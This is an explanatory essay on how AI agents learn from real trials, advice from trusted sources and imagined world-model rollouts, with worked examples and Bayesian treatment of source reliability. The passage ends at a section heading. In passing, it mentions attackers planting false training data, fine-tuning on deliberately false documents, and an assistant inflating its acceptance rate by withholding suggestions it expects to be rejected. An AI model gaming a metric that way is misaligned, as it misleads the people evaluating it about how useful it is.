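# How AI agents learn from what trusted sources tell them and from experience they imagine

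## Where can an agent's training data come from?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. Engineers usually train the agent on data instead of writing its behaviour by hand. The data can come from the agent's own interactions with the world, from what people or other systems tell it, or from a model of the world in which the agent simulates actions without taking them in the real world.

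Someone learning to pick mushrooms has the same choices as an agent. She can taste what she finds, ask a neighbour who has picked in those woods for thirty years, or study a map the night before and think the trip through, predicting that the north slope will be wet and that she'll need an hour to walk back before it gets dark at five. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the mushroom example to point out that tasting is a risky way to find out which ones are deadly, and that most people would rather learn from others.

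The forager gets *real experience* from tasting, meaning observations and rewards that her own actions produced in the real world. The neighbour's warning is *communicated data*, a term that also covers demonstrations and feedback. The evening with the map yields *imagined experience*, which for a machine is only a label for states and rewards that a model predicts and the agent then trains on.

### Terms and notation

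Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s (where the forager stands, what is in the basket, how much light remains), and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), where T is the transition function. The agent also receives a reward r, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, today usually a trained neural network.

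Rewards arrive over time, and the agent aims for the largest discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a nearby clearing offers the forager a reward of 2 at once, while a distant wood costs her 1 for each of two stretches of walking and then pays 5. With γ = 0.9 the distant wood is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 2.15, and she should walk. With γ = 0.8 it is worth 1.4, and she should stay.

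A *world model* predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. It may be a network trained on data or a hand-written program. A *rollout* is a sequence of actions and their results, whether predicted or actual. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto call a model's output *hypothetical experience* and define planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy.

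This scheme of states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount does not include the neighbour's advice. *Select-to-Act* (2026) adds it as a set of natural-language sentences. These are tips, often useful only at one stage of the task, and they need not form a complete procedure.

### How the sources differ

| | Real experience | Communicated data | Imagined experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Time, equipment and materials for every trial | Low for the agent, sometimes high for whoever writes or demonstrates | Computing time, once a model exists |
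| Danger while learning | Real harm, sometimes permanent | None until the agent acts on it | None until the agent acts on it |
| Coverage | What the agent has actually done | Whatever the source knows and can convey, including things the agent should never try | Whatever the model can represent, with less accuracy far from the data behind it |
| Who controls the content | The environment and the agent's own choices | The source | The model, and so whoever or whatever supplied its data |
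| How errors come to light | Further trials contradict the belief | Another source disagrees, or a real trial does | Real outcomes differ from the predictions |

Real experience is the data most likely to be true, but it often misses rare events. If a mushroom makes one eater in fifty ill, a forager who eats it twenty times has about a two in three chance of noticing nothing. The neighbour could warn the forager in a single sentence. Sumers and colleagues say that one advantage of language is that a speaker can refer to rare or hazardous things outside the listener's experience.

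The last row of the table matters most for what follows. If the forager wrongly believes that a slope is dry, she will find out when she walks there. But when she imagines the walk at her kitchen table, every run-through agrees with the map because she used the map to imagine it, so more run-throughs add no evidence about the slope.

### Why real experience runs short

Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that the time and resources needed for each action now limit agents more than their learning algorithms do. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, has produced superhuman play at Go and gold-medal results in mathematics and programming contests. A trial in those settings takes little time, but a robot can act only as fast as its hardware allows. In machine-learning engineering, a single action may involve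 training a model for days, and in science, validating a result can take months. Ten thousand trials take under three hours at one second each, but about 27 years at one day each.

Slow trials also make the data out of date. Training continues while a trial runs, so by the time the reward arrives, the policy is no longer the one that chose the action. Standard methods correct for this by weighting the trial by the probability that the current policy would take the action, divided by the probability under the old policy. But if fifty updates each raise a rare action's probability by 5 per cent, this ratio compounds to 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11, whereas the common algorithms rely on it staying near 1. As Yang explains, either a few trials then dominate the learning, or the algorithm clips the ratios and learns almost nothing.

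Some trials are quick but too risky to run. An agent that learns to use a computer on somebody's live account can transfer real money, and later training can't undo the transfer. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists running costs, strict safety constraints and the lack of good simulators as themes that recur across practical applications. In other fields, it is no longer possible to collect more data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives medical trials and trading markets as examples.

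Engineers have several ways around the shortage, but each has drawbacks. Expert demonstrations are expensive to collect, and agents that only imitate them often fail on unfamiliar tasks. Learning from a fixed log of past trials is unstable and forces the agent to be pessimistic about anything the log does not contain. A hand-coded simulator, which is a world model written by programmers to stand in for the real environment, differs from reality in ways they did not foresee. Yang therefore proposes that agents practise mostly in a *learned* world model and act in the real world sparingly, to gather data and check results.

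Yang's account of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solution. The work is a position paper and does not test the proposal against competing approaches across the fields it discusses. Yang also concedes that science and engineering, where trials are most expensive, have little experimental data from which to learn a model.

### Instructions and reports

The neighbour can give an *instruction* about what to do, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a *report* about what is true, such as "the blue ones are bad". Sumers and colleagues, who call reports about rewards "descriptions", worked out when a helpful speaker should use each.

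The mushrooms come in nine kinds, each with a colour and a pattern. Each colour and each pattern has a fixed value, and a mushroom's reward is the sum of its two values. The forager meets patches of three kinds at a time, which makes 84 possible patches. An instruction to pick one particular kind applies only in the 28 patches that contain that kind. In the other 56, a forager who takes the instruction literally picks at random. A report about green mushrooms is relevant to the 64 patches that contain one.

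Whether instructions or reports work better therefore depends on how long the listener will be on her own. In simulation, instructions did better than reports on the patch that speaker and listener could both see, earning the highest possible average reward. As the number of unseen patches grew, reports began to do better than instructions. People followed roughly the same pattern. When 99 participants each advised 28 imaginary tourists, they favoured instructions for tourists who would visit a single patch and reports for those who would visit more.

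The researchers then passed this advice to a simulated learner and measured its regret, the reward it lost compared with always making the best choice. After 25 picks, regret was 12.14 for a learner with only its own experience, 10.23 for one that took the advice literally, and 9.42 for one that also considered why a guide who knew how many patches lay ahead would choose those words. An advised learner still had to try mushrooms itself, but it started from a better guess. These results assume good guides, since the participants knew the true values and their task was to help.

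### Training on a text and reading it

A language model can take in a report in two ways. Its developers can train it on the text, which makes a lasting change to the network's weights. Or somebody can place the text in the context window, the text that the model processes when it answers, and the effect ends once the text is gone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis in the field from learning during training towards learning during use. It adds that what agents do during use can itself become training data.

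The same sentence can have quite different effects when a model is fine-tuned on it (trained further on a small set of texts) and when it is placed in the model's context window. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of 2024. They used invented facts that could not have been in its training data, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In one test, they fine-tuned the model on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a short description, then asked for the name that fitted a description. The model got almost none right, because it kept choosing names that had been the correct completion during training. When the whole set of sentences was in its context window, it got nearly all the names right.

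Training sometimes generalises better than this. When the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge, fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversed questions. When the researchers had a model draw inferences from the texts in context and added those inferences to the training set, fine-tuning often did better than in-context learning. In experiments with artificial languages built on formal grammars, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning did better when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings.

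Training works well for questions that resemble the training text, but reading the text in context works better for questions that ask for the information in reverse. An agent trained on the sentence "death caps have white gills" may still fail to name the death cap when asked which white-gilled mushroom to avoid. Strictly speaking, though, only training counts as learning from communicated data, because only training changes the policy in a way that lasts after the text is gone.

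### Imagining to train and imagining to act

The forager at her kitchen table might be deciding where to go tomorrow, or she might be practising so that next month she takes the right turn without having to think. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) draws the same distinction for machines. In *decision-time planning*, the agent runs its model forward from the current state, compares the results, picks one action and usually discards the estimates. In *background planning*, it uses the model's output to keep improving a stored estimate of how good each action is in each state, and looks up that estimate when it has to act.

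Neither background planning nor decision-time planning is always better. In the analysis and small experiments by Alver and Precup, background planning did better among classical methods, which keep their values and models in tables. Among modern methods, decision-time planning did as well or better. One reason they give is that modern decision-time planners update their stored values only with real experience. Language-model agents seem to handle decision-time planning poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes hesitation, over-analysis and misread predictions in agents that could consult a world model before acting.

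Only background planning turns imagined experience into training data, and from here on "imagined experience" means experience used in this way. If an agent trains on a bad forecast, the error stays in its policy until something corrects it, whereas a bad forecast at decision time affects only one action, because the agent then forecasts again.

### Where the errors enter

The reliability of communicated data depends on the honesty and competence of whoever supplied it. A *trusted source* is one whose statements the agent learns from without checking each of them. This saves the agent trials, but those trials would have exposed any mistakes. The neighbour may misremember a mushroom, have a different wood in mind, or want to keep the best places for herself. In machine learning, an attacker may plant false data on purpose. Even a source that means well may say something false. In the model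 that Sumers and colleagues built, a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward will sometimes claim that a mushroom's spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, because the exaggeration leads the listener to make better choices. Their human participants regularly chose the true statement instead.

Imagined experience can be false even when nobody deceives the agent. Training inside a model raises the discounted sum of r̂ under T̂, where r̂ and T̂ are the model's estimates of the rewards and transitions. The goal is to raise the discounted sum of r under T, the true rewards and transitions. The two sums tend to rise together where the estimates are close, but where the estimates are wrong, training pushes the policy towards whatever the model overrates. Suppose the forager's map shows a bridge that fell down years ago. Every imagined trip across it saves her an hour, so the more she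 practises, the more strongly she will prefer the route that relies on it.

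## How does an agent turn what it is told into something it has learned?

A forager who hears that death cap mushrooms kill can avoid them for the rest of her life. To do the same, a machine needs a procedure that takes in a sentence and changes how the machine acts afterwards. Researchers have proposed such procedures since the late 1950s. We can compare them using a sentence that an operator might give to an agent in charge of a pumping station: "the red valve must be closed before the pump starts".

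### McCarthy's Advice Taker

McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by making statements to it, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside. He planned to design it with Marvin Minsky. In a progress report, the two described the language they meant to write it in, which manipulated symbolic expressions and later became Lisp.

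The Advice Taker would store its knowledge as a list of sentences in formal logic and draw the immediate conclusions from them. Some conclusions would be facts and others commands, which the program would carry out. Suppose the list contains the valve sentence along with "the red valve is open" and "the pump has to start now". The program deduces "close the red valve" and closes it. If someone later adds that the valve has jammed open, the program can deduce that the pump has to stay off, although nobody gave it that instruction.

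McCarthy was reacting to the learning programs of his day. Arthur Samuel's draughts program could adjust the weight it gave to factors that Samuel had chosen, and avoid repeating play that had led to a lost position. But it could not discover a strategic principle such as "the opposition", because it had no simple way to represent one. McCarthy concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. He therefore put off learning from experience until his own program could take advice.

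He also compared commands with statements. Programmers mostly give machines commands, while people mostly tell each other about the situation and add a few commands about what they want. Commands run faster and assume no prior knowledge, but statements combine with what the listener already knows, have consequences that the speaker need not spell out, and depend less on the order in which they arrive. For example, the operator who gives the valve sentence doesn't have to know whether the valve is currently open.

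The scheme's weakness is that the program treats every statement as a premise. If the operator confused the red valve with the blue one, the program would deduce the wrong commands, and it would keep the false premise even if the pump room flooded, unless somebody corrected it.

### Five ways to train on advice

Later researchers mostly replaced deduction with training, so that the agent could correct the advice using results from the environment. The table shows how each of five mechanisms uses the valve sentence.

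| Mechanism | What the agent receives | What changes | What becomes of the valve sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled advice | A rule in a formal language | The values the agent gives to actions | Closing the valve scores higher, or starting the pump scores lower |
| Manuals | Ordinary text, available during play | Weights that link words to states and actions | The agent finds the sentence when it is relevant |
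| Language as an observation | Words that arrive alongside images | The world model, then the policy | The model predicts a bad result from starting too early |
| Documents turned into weights | A text, or many rewritten versions of it | The language model's weights | The model answers correctly without seeing the sentence |
| Corrections | Edited work, or comments on an attempt | The language model's weights | The agent puts the steps in the right order next time |

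The main results on compiled advice, manuals and language as an observation date from before 2025. Current work concentrates on documents and corrections because most agents are now built on language models.

### Compiled advice

Many agents learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a human observer give such an agent advice at any time, written in a simple programming language. A compiler turned each piece of advice into new units inside the network that computed Q. Ordinary reinforcement learning then continued and could strengthen, refine or cancel the new units.

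For the valve, the observer would write something like "IF a pump start is due AND the red valve is open THEN close the red valve". A network unit can represent the two conditions by adding up its inputs and passing the sum through a curve that runs from 0 to 1. If each condition has a weight of 4 and the unit subtracts 6 from the total, the sum is 2 when both conditions hold, and the output is 0.88. When only one holds, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12. This output feeds into the value of "close the red valve", so the action scores higher in the situation the operator described. Later training can change these weights like any others in the network.

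Maclin and Shavlik tested the idea in a video game with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect, in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, an earlier version from 1994. Lecture slides by Nandivada (2000), *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, reproduce the results. Agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice earned an average total reward of 1.32. Agents that received one of four sets of advice after 1,000 of their 3,000 episodes earned between 1.72 and 2.01. Agents with advice on eliminating enemies captured 0.44 enemies per game, compared with 0.15 for agents without advice, and agents with advice on being surrounded survived longest. Agents earned about the same final reward whether they received advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes.

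An even simpler method keeps the advice outside the learned network. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) used it in simulated football, where three players tried to keep the ball from two opponents. Whenever a rule applied, the program added 2.0 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2.0 from the value of a discouraged one. The rule never changed, but the agent could "unlearn" it by adjusting its own estimate to offset it. Players with the rule "hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres" consistently kept possession for longer than players without it, although they did not learn faster.

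Suppose the pumping agent values starting the pump at 3.1 and closing the valve at 2.4. The advice subtracts 2.0 from starting while the valve is open, which lowers it to 1.1, so the agent closes the valve. Now suppose the advice is wrong because the operator was thinking of a different pump. If each trial start closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the agent's total and the true value of 3.1, the agent needs ten trial starts before it again prefers starting to closing the valve. Because the advice discourages starting, the agent may try it only once in every twenty opportunities, and recovery then takes about two hundred opportunities. An agent can recover from bad advice, but recovery takes longer when the advice discourages the action that would show it is wrong.

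Compiled advice first has to be translated, because operators speak English and the agent takes formal rules. Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote English versions of 500 formal coaching rules and trained a parser on the pairs. The parser translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and got most of the others largely right. Their football experiments used rules already written in the formal language.

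### Manuals that guide play

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) did without the translator. Their agent used the official manual to help it play the strategy game Civilization II. A manual is harder to use than a list of rules because it contains background information, describes several strategies and leaves out many situations. One passage recommends founding a city on plains or grassland with a river running through it. Without that advice, a player would have to found cities in many kinds of places and see how the games turned out.

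Before choosing a move, the agent used Monte-Carlo search to play out many simulated games from the current position. In each position, a neural network selected the sentence of the manual that seemed most relevant. The network labelled some words as describing actions and others as describing the state, then combined them with features of the game to estimate Q, the value of each possible move. Nobody marked the right sentences or labels in advance. The network learned only from the scores of the simulated games, so readings of the manual that led to better play became more likely.

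The agent won over 65 per cent of full-length games against the game's built-in AI, 34 percentage points more than a player that used the same kind of search without a manual. Because both players could search, the comparison is good evidence that the text itself helped. Adding the grammatical structure of the sentences improved play further.

At the pumping station, such an agent would need a simulator of the plant. It would learn to connect the word "valve" with the valve on its control panel, and "closed" with the action of closing it, because simulated runs went better when it used these connections. The word "before" is harder to connect with anything on the panel, so the agent would have to learn most of its meaning by simulating the steps in both orders.

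The operator's sentence stays in the manual throughout, and training changes only how the agent reads it. This helps when the plant changes, because the operator can edit the manual. However, the agent no longer has the advice if it loses the manual.

### Language as an observation

A report such as "the floor is wet" doesn't name an action, so an agent can't map it onto one of its own. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World with Language*, addressed this with an agent called Dynalang, which treats words as part of what it observes. At each step the agent receives an image and a piece of text. Its world model compresses both into an internal state and learns to predict the images, text and rewards that follow. The agent then trains its policy on imagined experience generated by the world model.

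This system uses the valve sentence to predict what will happen. Without the sentence, the model may assign equal probability to a normal start and a flood. With it, the model should predict a flood if the pump starts with the valve open. A policy trained on those predictions learns to close the valve, even though the sentence never went through a translator and nobody labelled it as advice.

This works only if the model's training included warnings followed by the things they warned about. Without those examples, the warning would not change what the model predicts about the pump. This dependence on experience also gives some protection against false warnings, because a model trained on many of them will shift its predictions less when it receives another. Other researchers get a similar result by explicitly calculating a Bayesian update of the agent's model, with the advice as evidence.

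In a simulated home, Dynalang did better when it was given hints, including ones about how objects behave and where things are. It can also train its world model on text alone, with no actions or rewards. These results come from small simulated environments, but they show that a report can help a policy without first being turned into an instruction.

### Documents turned into weights

A language model can already read, so the difficulty is instead to make it *internalise* the valve sentence, which means treating the content as true when it answers or acts later, when the text is no longer available.

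**Plain fine-tuning** uses the new document as it stands. For a text with words w₁, w₂, …, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each word given the words before it. The valve sentence has ten words, and the model can already predict some of them, such as "be" after "must". Most of the new information lies in "closed", "before" and "pump".

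Training once on a sentence teaches a model little. The weights change only slightly, because large steps would damage what the model already knows, and later training on other texts can overwrite the change. More importantly, each term in the loss covers one word in one context. Training makes "closed" more likely after "the red valve must be", but no term covers the question "what should I check before I start the pump?", where the pump comes first and the valve is the answer. Lampinen and colleagues found this failure on reversed questions. An agent must also recall the valve while looking at a control panel, without seeing any of the sentence's wording.

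**Rewriting** addresses this by turning one document into many. A model could rewrite the valve sentence as a question and answer, a numbered start-up procedure, an incident report about a flooded pump room, a conversation in which a trainee gets the order wrong, and a piece of control code. The wording changes between versions, but the relation between valve and pump stays the same. Memorising one string of words doesn't lower the loss on all of them, so training favours weights that represent the relation itself. Some versions also mention the pump before the valve, so the model trains on the relation in the direction that the original lacked.

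*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024) did this systematically for small collections of documents. The method lists the people, things and ideas in a document and has a language model write about the connections between them. The number of possible connections grows quickly, so a manual that mentions 20 components has 190 pairs. Training on the generated text helped a model answer questions about the documents from memory, while further training on the raw documents did not. Accuracy kept rising as the amount of generated text grew.

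In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own study material. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate sets of notes. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, then test it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to correct answers. After this training, the model answered more questions correctly when fine-tuned on its own notes than when fine-tuned on the passage alone. The method takes a lot of computation because judging each set of notes requires a separate round of fine-tuning. It also doesn't prevent forgetting, since the model did worse on earlier passages as it learned new ones.

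Rewriting adds no evidence about the plant, because every version comes from the original sentence and what the rewriting model had already learned about pumps. If the model changes "before the pump starts" to "whenever the pump is running", the error can appear in hundreds of training examples and look like agreement among many documents. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the claims in deliberately false documents, just as it teaches the claims in true ones.

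**Context distillation** trains on the behaviour that a text produces, where plain fine-tuning trains on the text. It uses two copies of a model. The teacher has the document d in its context window, the student does not, and training makes the student match the teacher:

L(θ) = average over prompts x of D( p₀(y | d, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

Here p₀ is the teacher, p_θ is the student and y is the response. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p₀ log(p₀/p_θ), which is zero when the teacher and student give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more.

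Suppose the prompt is "The red valve is open. Shall I start the pump?" The teacher, with the valve sentence in its context, answers "no" with probability 0.95, while the student, without that sentence, answers "no" with probability 0.4. The divergence is about 1 bit, and it falls to about 0.02 bits once training has raised the student's probability of "no" to 0.9. The valve sentence doesn't change the teacher's answer to a prompt about the weather, so the loss on that prompt keeps the student as it was.

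The choice of prompts matters because the student has no chance to learn the rule if none of them involve starting a pump. If the teacher misunderstands the document, the student also learns the misunderstanding, without having the text that would reveal it.

In the ordinary form of the method, the student trains on responses from the teacher or a dataset. In the *on-policy* form, the student writes the response itself and the teacher scores each word, which concentrates training on mistakes the student actually makes. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OEL, a system from the same year that extracts knowledge from an agent's interactions in online services and moves it into the weights by on-policy context distillation. Here the document is a record of the agent's recent experience, which makes the method similar to learning from corrections.

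### Corrections turned into training data

People who use an agent at work correct it all day, usually without thinking of this as teaching. *Echo* uses those corrections as training data. It argues that users will fix a bad proposal until it works because they are responsible for the final result. Dong and colleagues tested the approach with developers at Tencent Cloud on CodeBuddy, a programming assistant that suggests code at the cursor while the developer types.

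Each training example starts with a gap in a file, marked by the code before and after the cursor. The assistant proposes code for the gap, and the developer may accept it, edit it or ignore it. The system keeps watching until the developer moves to another file or changes one of the markers. It then takes the code between the markers as the answer the assistant should have given.

This raw answer is often much longer than the developer needed at that moment, so another language model cuts it down to one logical unit, such as a line or a function call. A verifier removes examples with broken code, passwords or malicious patterns. The researchers also kept some examples in which the right answer was to suggest nothing, at a ratio of one to ten in a set of 50,000. Too many of these examples made the assistant too likely to suggest nothing. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to produce the cleaned-up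 answer from the surrounding code.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.01 per cent with the earlier model to 37.55 per cent with the Echo model. This group's acceptance rate rose in every programming language the researchers list. The platform handled about 2.7 million requests a day, so the 50,000 training examples equal less than 2 per cent of one day's traffic.

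The acceptance rate probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. An assistant can raise it by making no suggestion when it expects a rejection, and Echo trains the model to do that. The share of all code that came from the assistant is harder to raise this way, and inside the company it rose only from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent. The model did become more useful, since it supplied more of the code and more of its suggestions were accepted. But the researchers kept changing the pipeline during the five months, so we can't tell from the internal trend how much of the gain came from the corrections and how much from the filtering. They also used a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a much stronger model might have less to gain.

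*Echo* also credits corrections with information that its training method doesn't use. Dong and colleagues argue that a correction is more informative than finished code because the difference between the model's proposal and the final version shows what the model did not know. But the loss in the code-completion system depends only on the surrounding code and the final answer, not on the rejected proposal. The model therefore learns what the developer wanted but gets no direct information about what was wrong with its own attempt.

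At the pumping station, the agent might write control code that starts the pump at once. An engineer inserts a line that closes the red valve first, and the corrected code becomes a training example. The example includes neither the operator's sentence nor the reason for the change. From this one edit, the model could learn to close the red valve before starting this pump, or to close valves before starting anything. Several edits in different parts of the plant would help it distinguish between the two. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a user's final version may also be a temporary workaround, which training would then turn into the agent's normal practice.

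Self-distillation from textual feedback lets an agent learn from the explanation in the feedback. Suppose the agent attempts a task and the operator comments that the red valve must be closed before the pump starts. A copy of the model, with the task, the attempt and the comment in its context, assigns new probabilities to each word of the attempt. The agent then trains to match those probabilities without the comment. This is context distillation with the feedback as the document, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

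Suppose the attempt was "start the pump, close the red valve, open the inlet, record the pressure". Without the comment, the agent gave "start the pump" a probability of 0.7 as the first step. The copy, which sees the comment, gives it 0.05 and prefers "close the red valve", but its probability for "record the pressure" hardly changes. Training therefore changes the step that caused the problem and leaves the correct steps mostly alone. The method depends on the model's ability to use the comment. If the model can't work out which step the operator means, the copy will be a poor teacher, and repeating the process will not fix that.

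### How much a sentence carries compared with a reward

Most reinforcement learning for language models scores each attempt with a single number at the end, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Dong and colleagues call this kind of signal evaluative rather than instructive, because it rates a response without indicating how to improve it.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. Suppose the start-up procedure has ten steps, and the agent knows that exactly one pair must come in a fixed order, but not which pair or which order. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possibilities of the form "X before Y". The valve sentence identifies one of them, so if all are equally likely, it carries log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits.

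The agent can also find the rule by trial. Whatever order it tries first, 45 of the 90 possible rules would allow that order and 45 would forbid it, so either result halves the list and gives the agent exactly 1 bit. Even with perfectly chosen trials, the agent needs up to seven to be certain of the rule, and some will flood the pump room. A reward gives less information when the outcome is easy to guess. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each attempt yields only 0.08 bits on average, so gaining 6.5 bits takes about 80 attempts.

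The learning algorithm also has to work out which action led to the reward. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning applies a single failure signal to the whole attempt, so it makes all four steps of the pumping procedure less likely, including the two that were correct. Over many attempts, the correct steps also appear in successes and become more likely again. The operator's comment mentions the valve and the pump specifically, so self-distillation can change the faulty steps after one failure.

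The agent can gain at most 6.5 bits from the sentence, and plain fine-tuning on it once may capture very little of that. Rewards also have advantages that the calculation leaves out. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code with tests, it can produce millions of rewards at almost no cost, while each useful comment takes somebody's time. Dong and colleagues themselves credit large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with major gains in reasoning.

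The calculation also assumes that the operator is right. If she names the wrong valve, the agent rules out the true rule along with 88 false ones. A trial start yields only 1 bit, but the agent observes the pump directly and doesn't have to rely on the operator.

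## How far should an agent believe a source?

An agent that relies on the operator has to decide how much to change its beliefs when she tells it something. Probability theory gives a rule for this. Suppose the forager plans to cross a footbridge, and her neighbour tells her that the bridge is down. The bridge is down on one day in a hundred. When asked, the neighbour gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the bridge is up or down.

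Over 1,000 such days, the bridge is down on 10, and the neighbour says it is down on 9 of them. The bridge is up on the other 990, but the neighbour says it is down on 99 of those. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a fallen bridge are true, so a forager who hears one should put the probability that the bridge is down at about 8 per cent.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. For a claim H and a report r,

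P(H | r) / P(not H | r) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(r | H) / P(r | not H)]

The left side gives the odds on the claim after the report, and the first bracket gives the odds before it. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the odds become 1/99 × 0.9/0.1 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12.

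So a report can be probably false even when its source is right nine times in ten. It may still be worth acting on. If a detour adds 20 minutes and a fallen bridge would add five hours, an 8 per cent risk that the bridge has fallen adds about 25 minutes on average, so the forager should take the detour.

The likelihood ratio depends on how often the source would make this particular claim if it were false, so the figure of 90 per cent isn't enough to determine it. Suppose instead that exactly one of 100 bridges is down, each as likely as the others, and the neighbour says it is number 37. The prior probability is again 1 per cent and the neighbour is again right 90 per cent of the time. But a mistaken neighbour could have named any of 99 wrong bridges, so the chance of hearing "37" when bridge 37 is not the one down is about 0.1 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 891, and the forager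 should be 90 per cent sure that bridge 37 is down.

### Second opinions and copies

Suppose a second villager also says that the single footbridge is down. If this villager is equally reliable and went to look independently, the forager multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81/99, and the probability rises to 45 per cent. A third such report would raise it to 88 per cent.

If the second villager only repeats what the neighbour said, the report would be the same whether the bridge is up or down. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 8 per cent. If the villager repeats the neighbour half the time and goes to look the other half, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.7, and the probability rises only to 14 per cent.

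Rewritten training texts are copies in the same sense, so three hundred versions of one report should count as one.

### A channel that somebody else may control

Now suppose the neighbour sends text messages, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody else controls the phone and will write "the bridge is down" whether or not it is. If the bridge is down, the message arrives with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. If it is up, the message arrives with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 4.8.

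More messages barely help. The table assumes that an honest neighbour looks again before each message, with an independent 10 per cent chance of error each time.

| Messages, all saying "down" | Ratio if the phone is secure | Probability that the bridge is down | Ratio with a 10% chance of control | Probability that the bridge is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8% | 4.8 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 81 | 45% | 7.6 | 7.1% |
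| 3 | 729 | 88% | 7.5 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | almost 100% | 4.1 | 4.0% |

The ratio peaks at about 7.6 and then falls, because an honest neighbour who errs one time in ten would probably have made at least one mistake in ten messages, while an impostor would have made none. The probability that someone else controls the phone rises from 10 to 51 per cent after the first message, and to 97 per cent after ten.

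Even if the neighbour never made a mistake, the message would arrive at least 10 per cent of the time when the bridge is up, so the ratio could not exceed 10. To bring a claim with a prior of 1 per cent up to even odds, the forager needs a ratio of 99, which is possible only if the chance that an impostor controls the phone is about 1 per cent or less. A second phone helps only if a different person would have to take it over. If one impostor would control both phones, a message from each gives a combined ratio of 7.6, the same as two messages from one phone.

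### A speaker with something to gain

Most sources that mislead people are neither impostors nor careless. They want something. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, set out a Bayesian model of such speakers that comes from psychology. The speaker values the listener's action a at

R(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

where R_L is the listener's reward, R_S is the speaker's own, and λ measures the speaker's benevolence from 0 to 1. The probability that the speaker says something grows with exp(β × R), where R is the value the speaker expects if the listener takes the words at face value, and β measures how consistently the speaker picks the better option. The listener then applies Bayes' theorem to what the speaker said.

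Suppose a mushroom knife is equally likely to be good, worth +1 to the forager, or bad, worth −1, and β is 2. A friend with λ = 0.8 and nothing to gain would recommend a good knife with probability 0.83 and a bad one with probability 0.17, so her recommendation raises the forager's confidence that the knife is good from 50 to 83 per cent. A seller with λ = 0.2 and a commission worth 1 would recommend a good knife with probability 0.88 and a bad one with probability 0.77, so his recommendation raises the forager's confidence only to 53 per cent. If the forager doesn't know the commission, she has to average over its possible values.

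People seem to reason roughly this way. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian model of this type best described how people use advice, and other work showing that speakers can exploit gaps in their listeners' reasoning.

In simple cases, language models consider a source's intentions and incentives when deciding how far to believe it. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, another player's answer to a counting task. The models moved their own estimates further when told they had spied on the answer than when told the other player had offered it as advice, and further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed. When the researchers varied a recommender's closeness and payment, the judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated with the Bayesian model at above 0.78. Reasoning models did worse, with correlations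 between 0.32 and 0.72. On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results, so the models had some of the ability but did not apply it reliably to messy text.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

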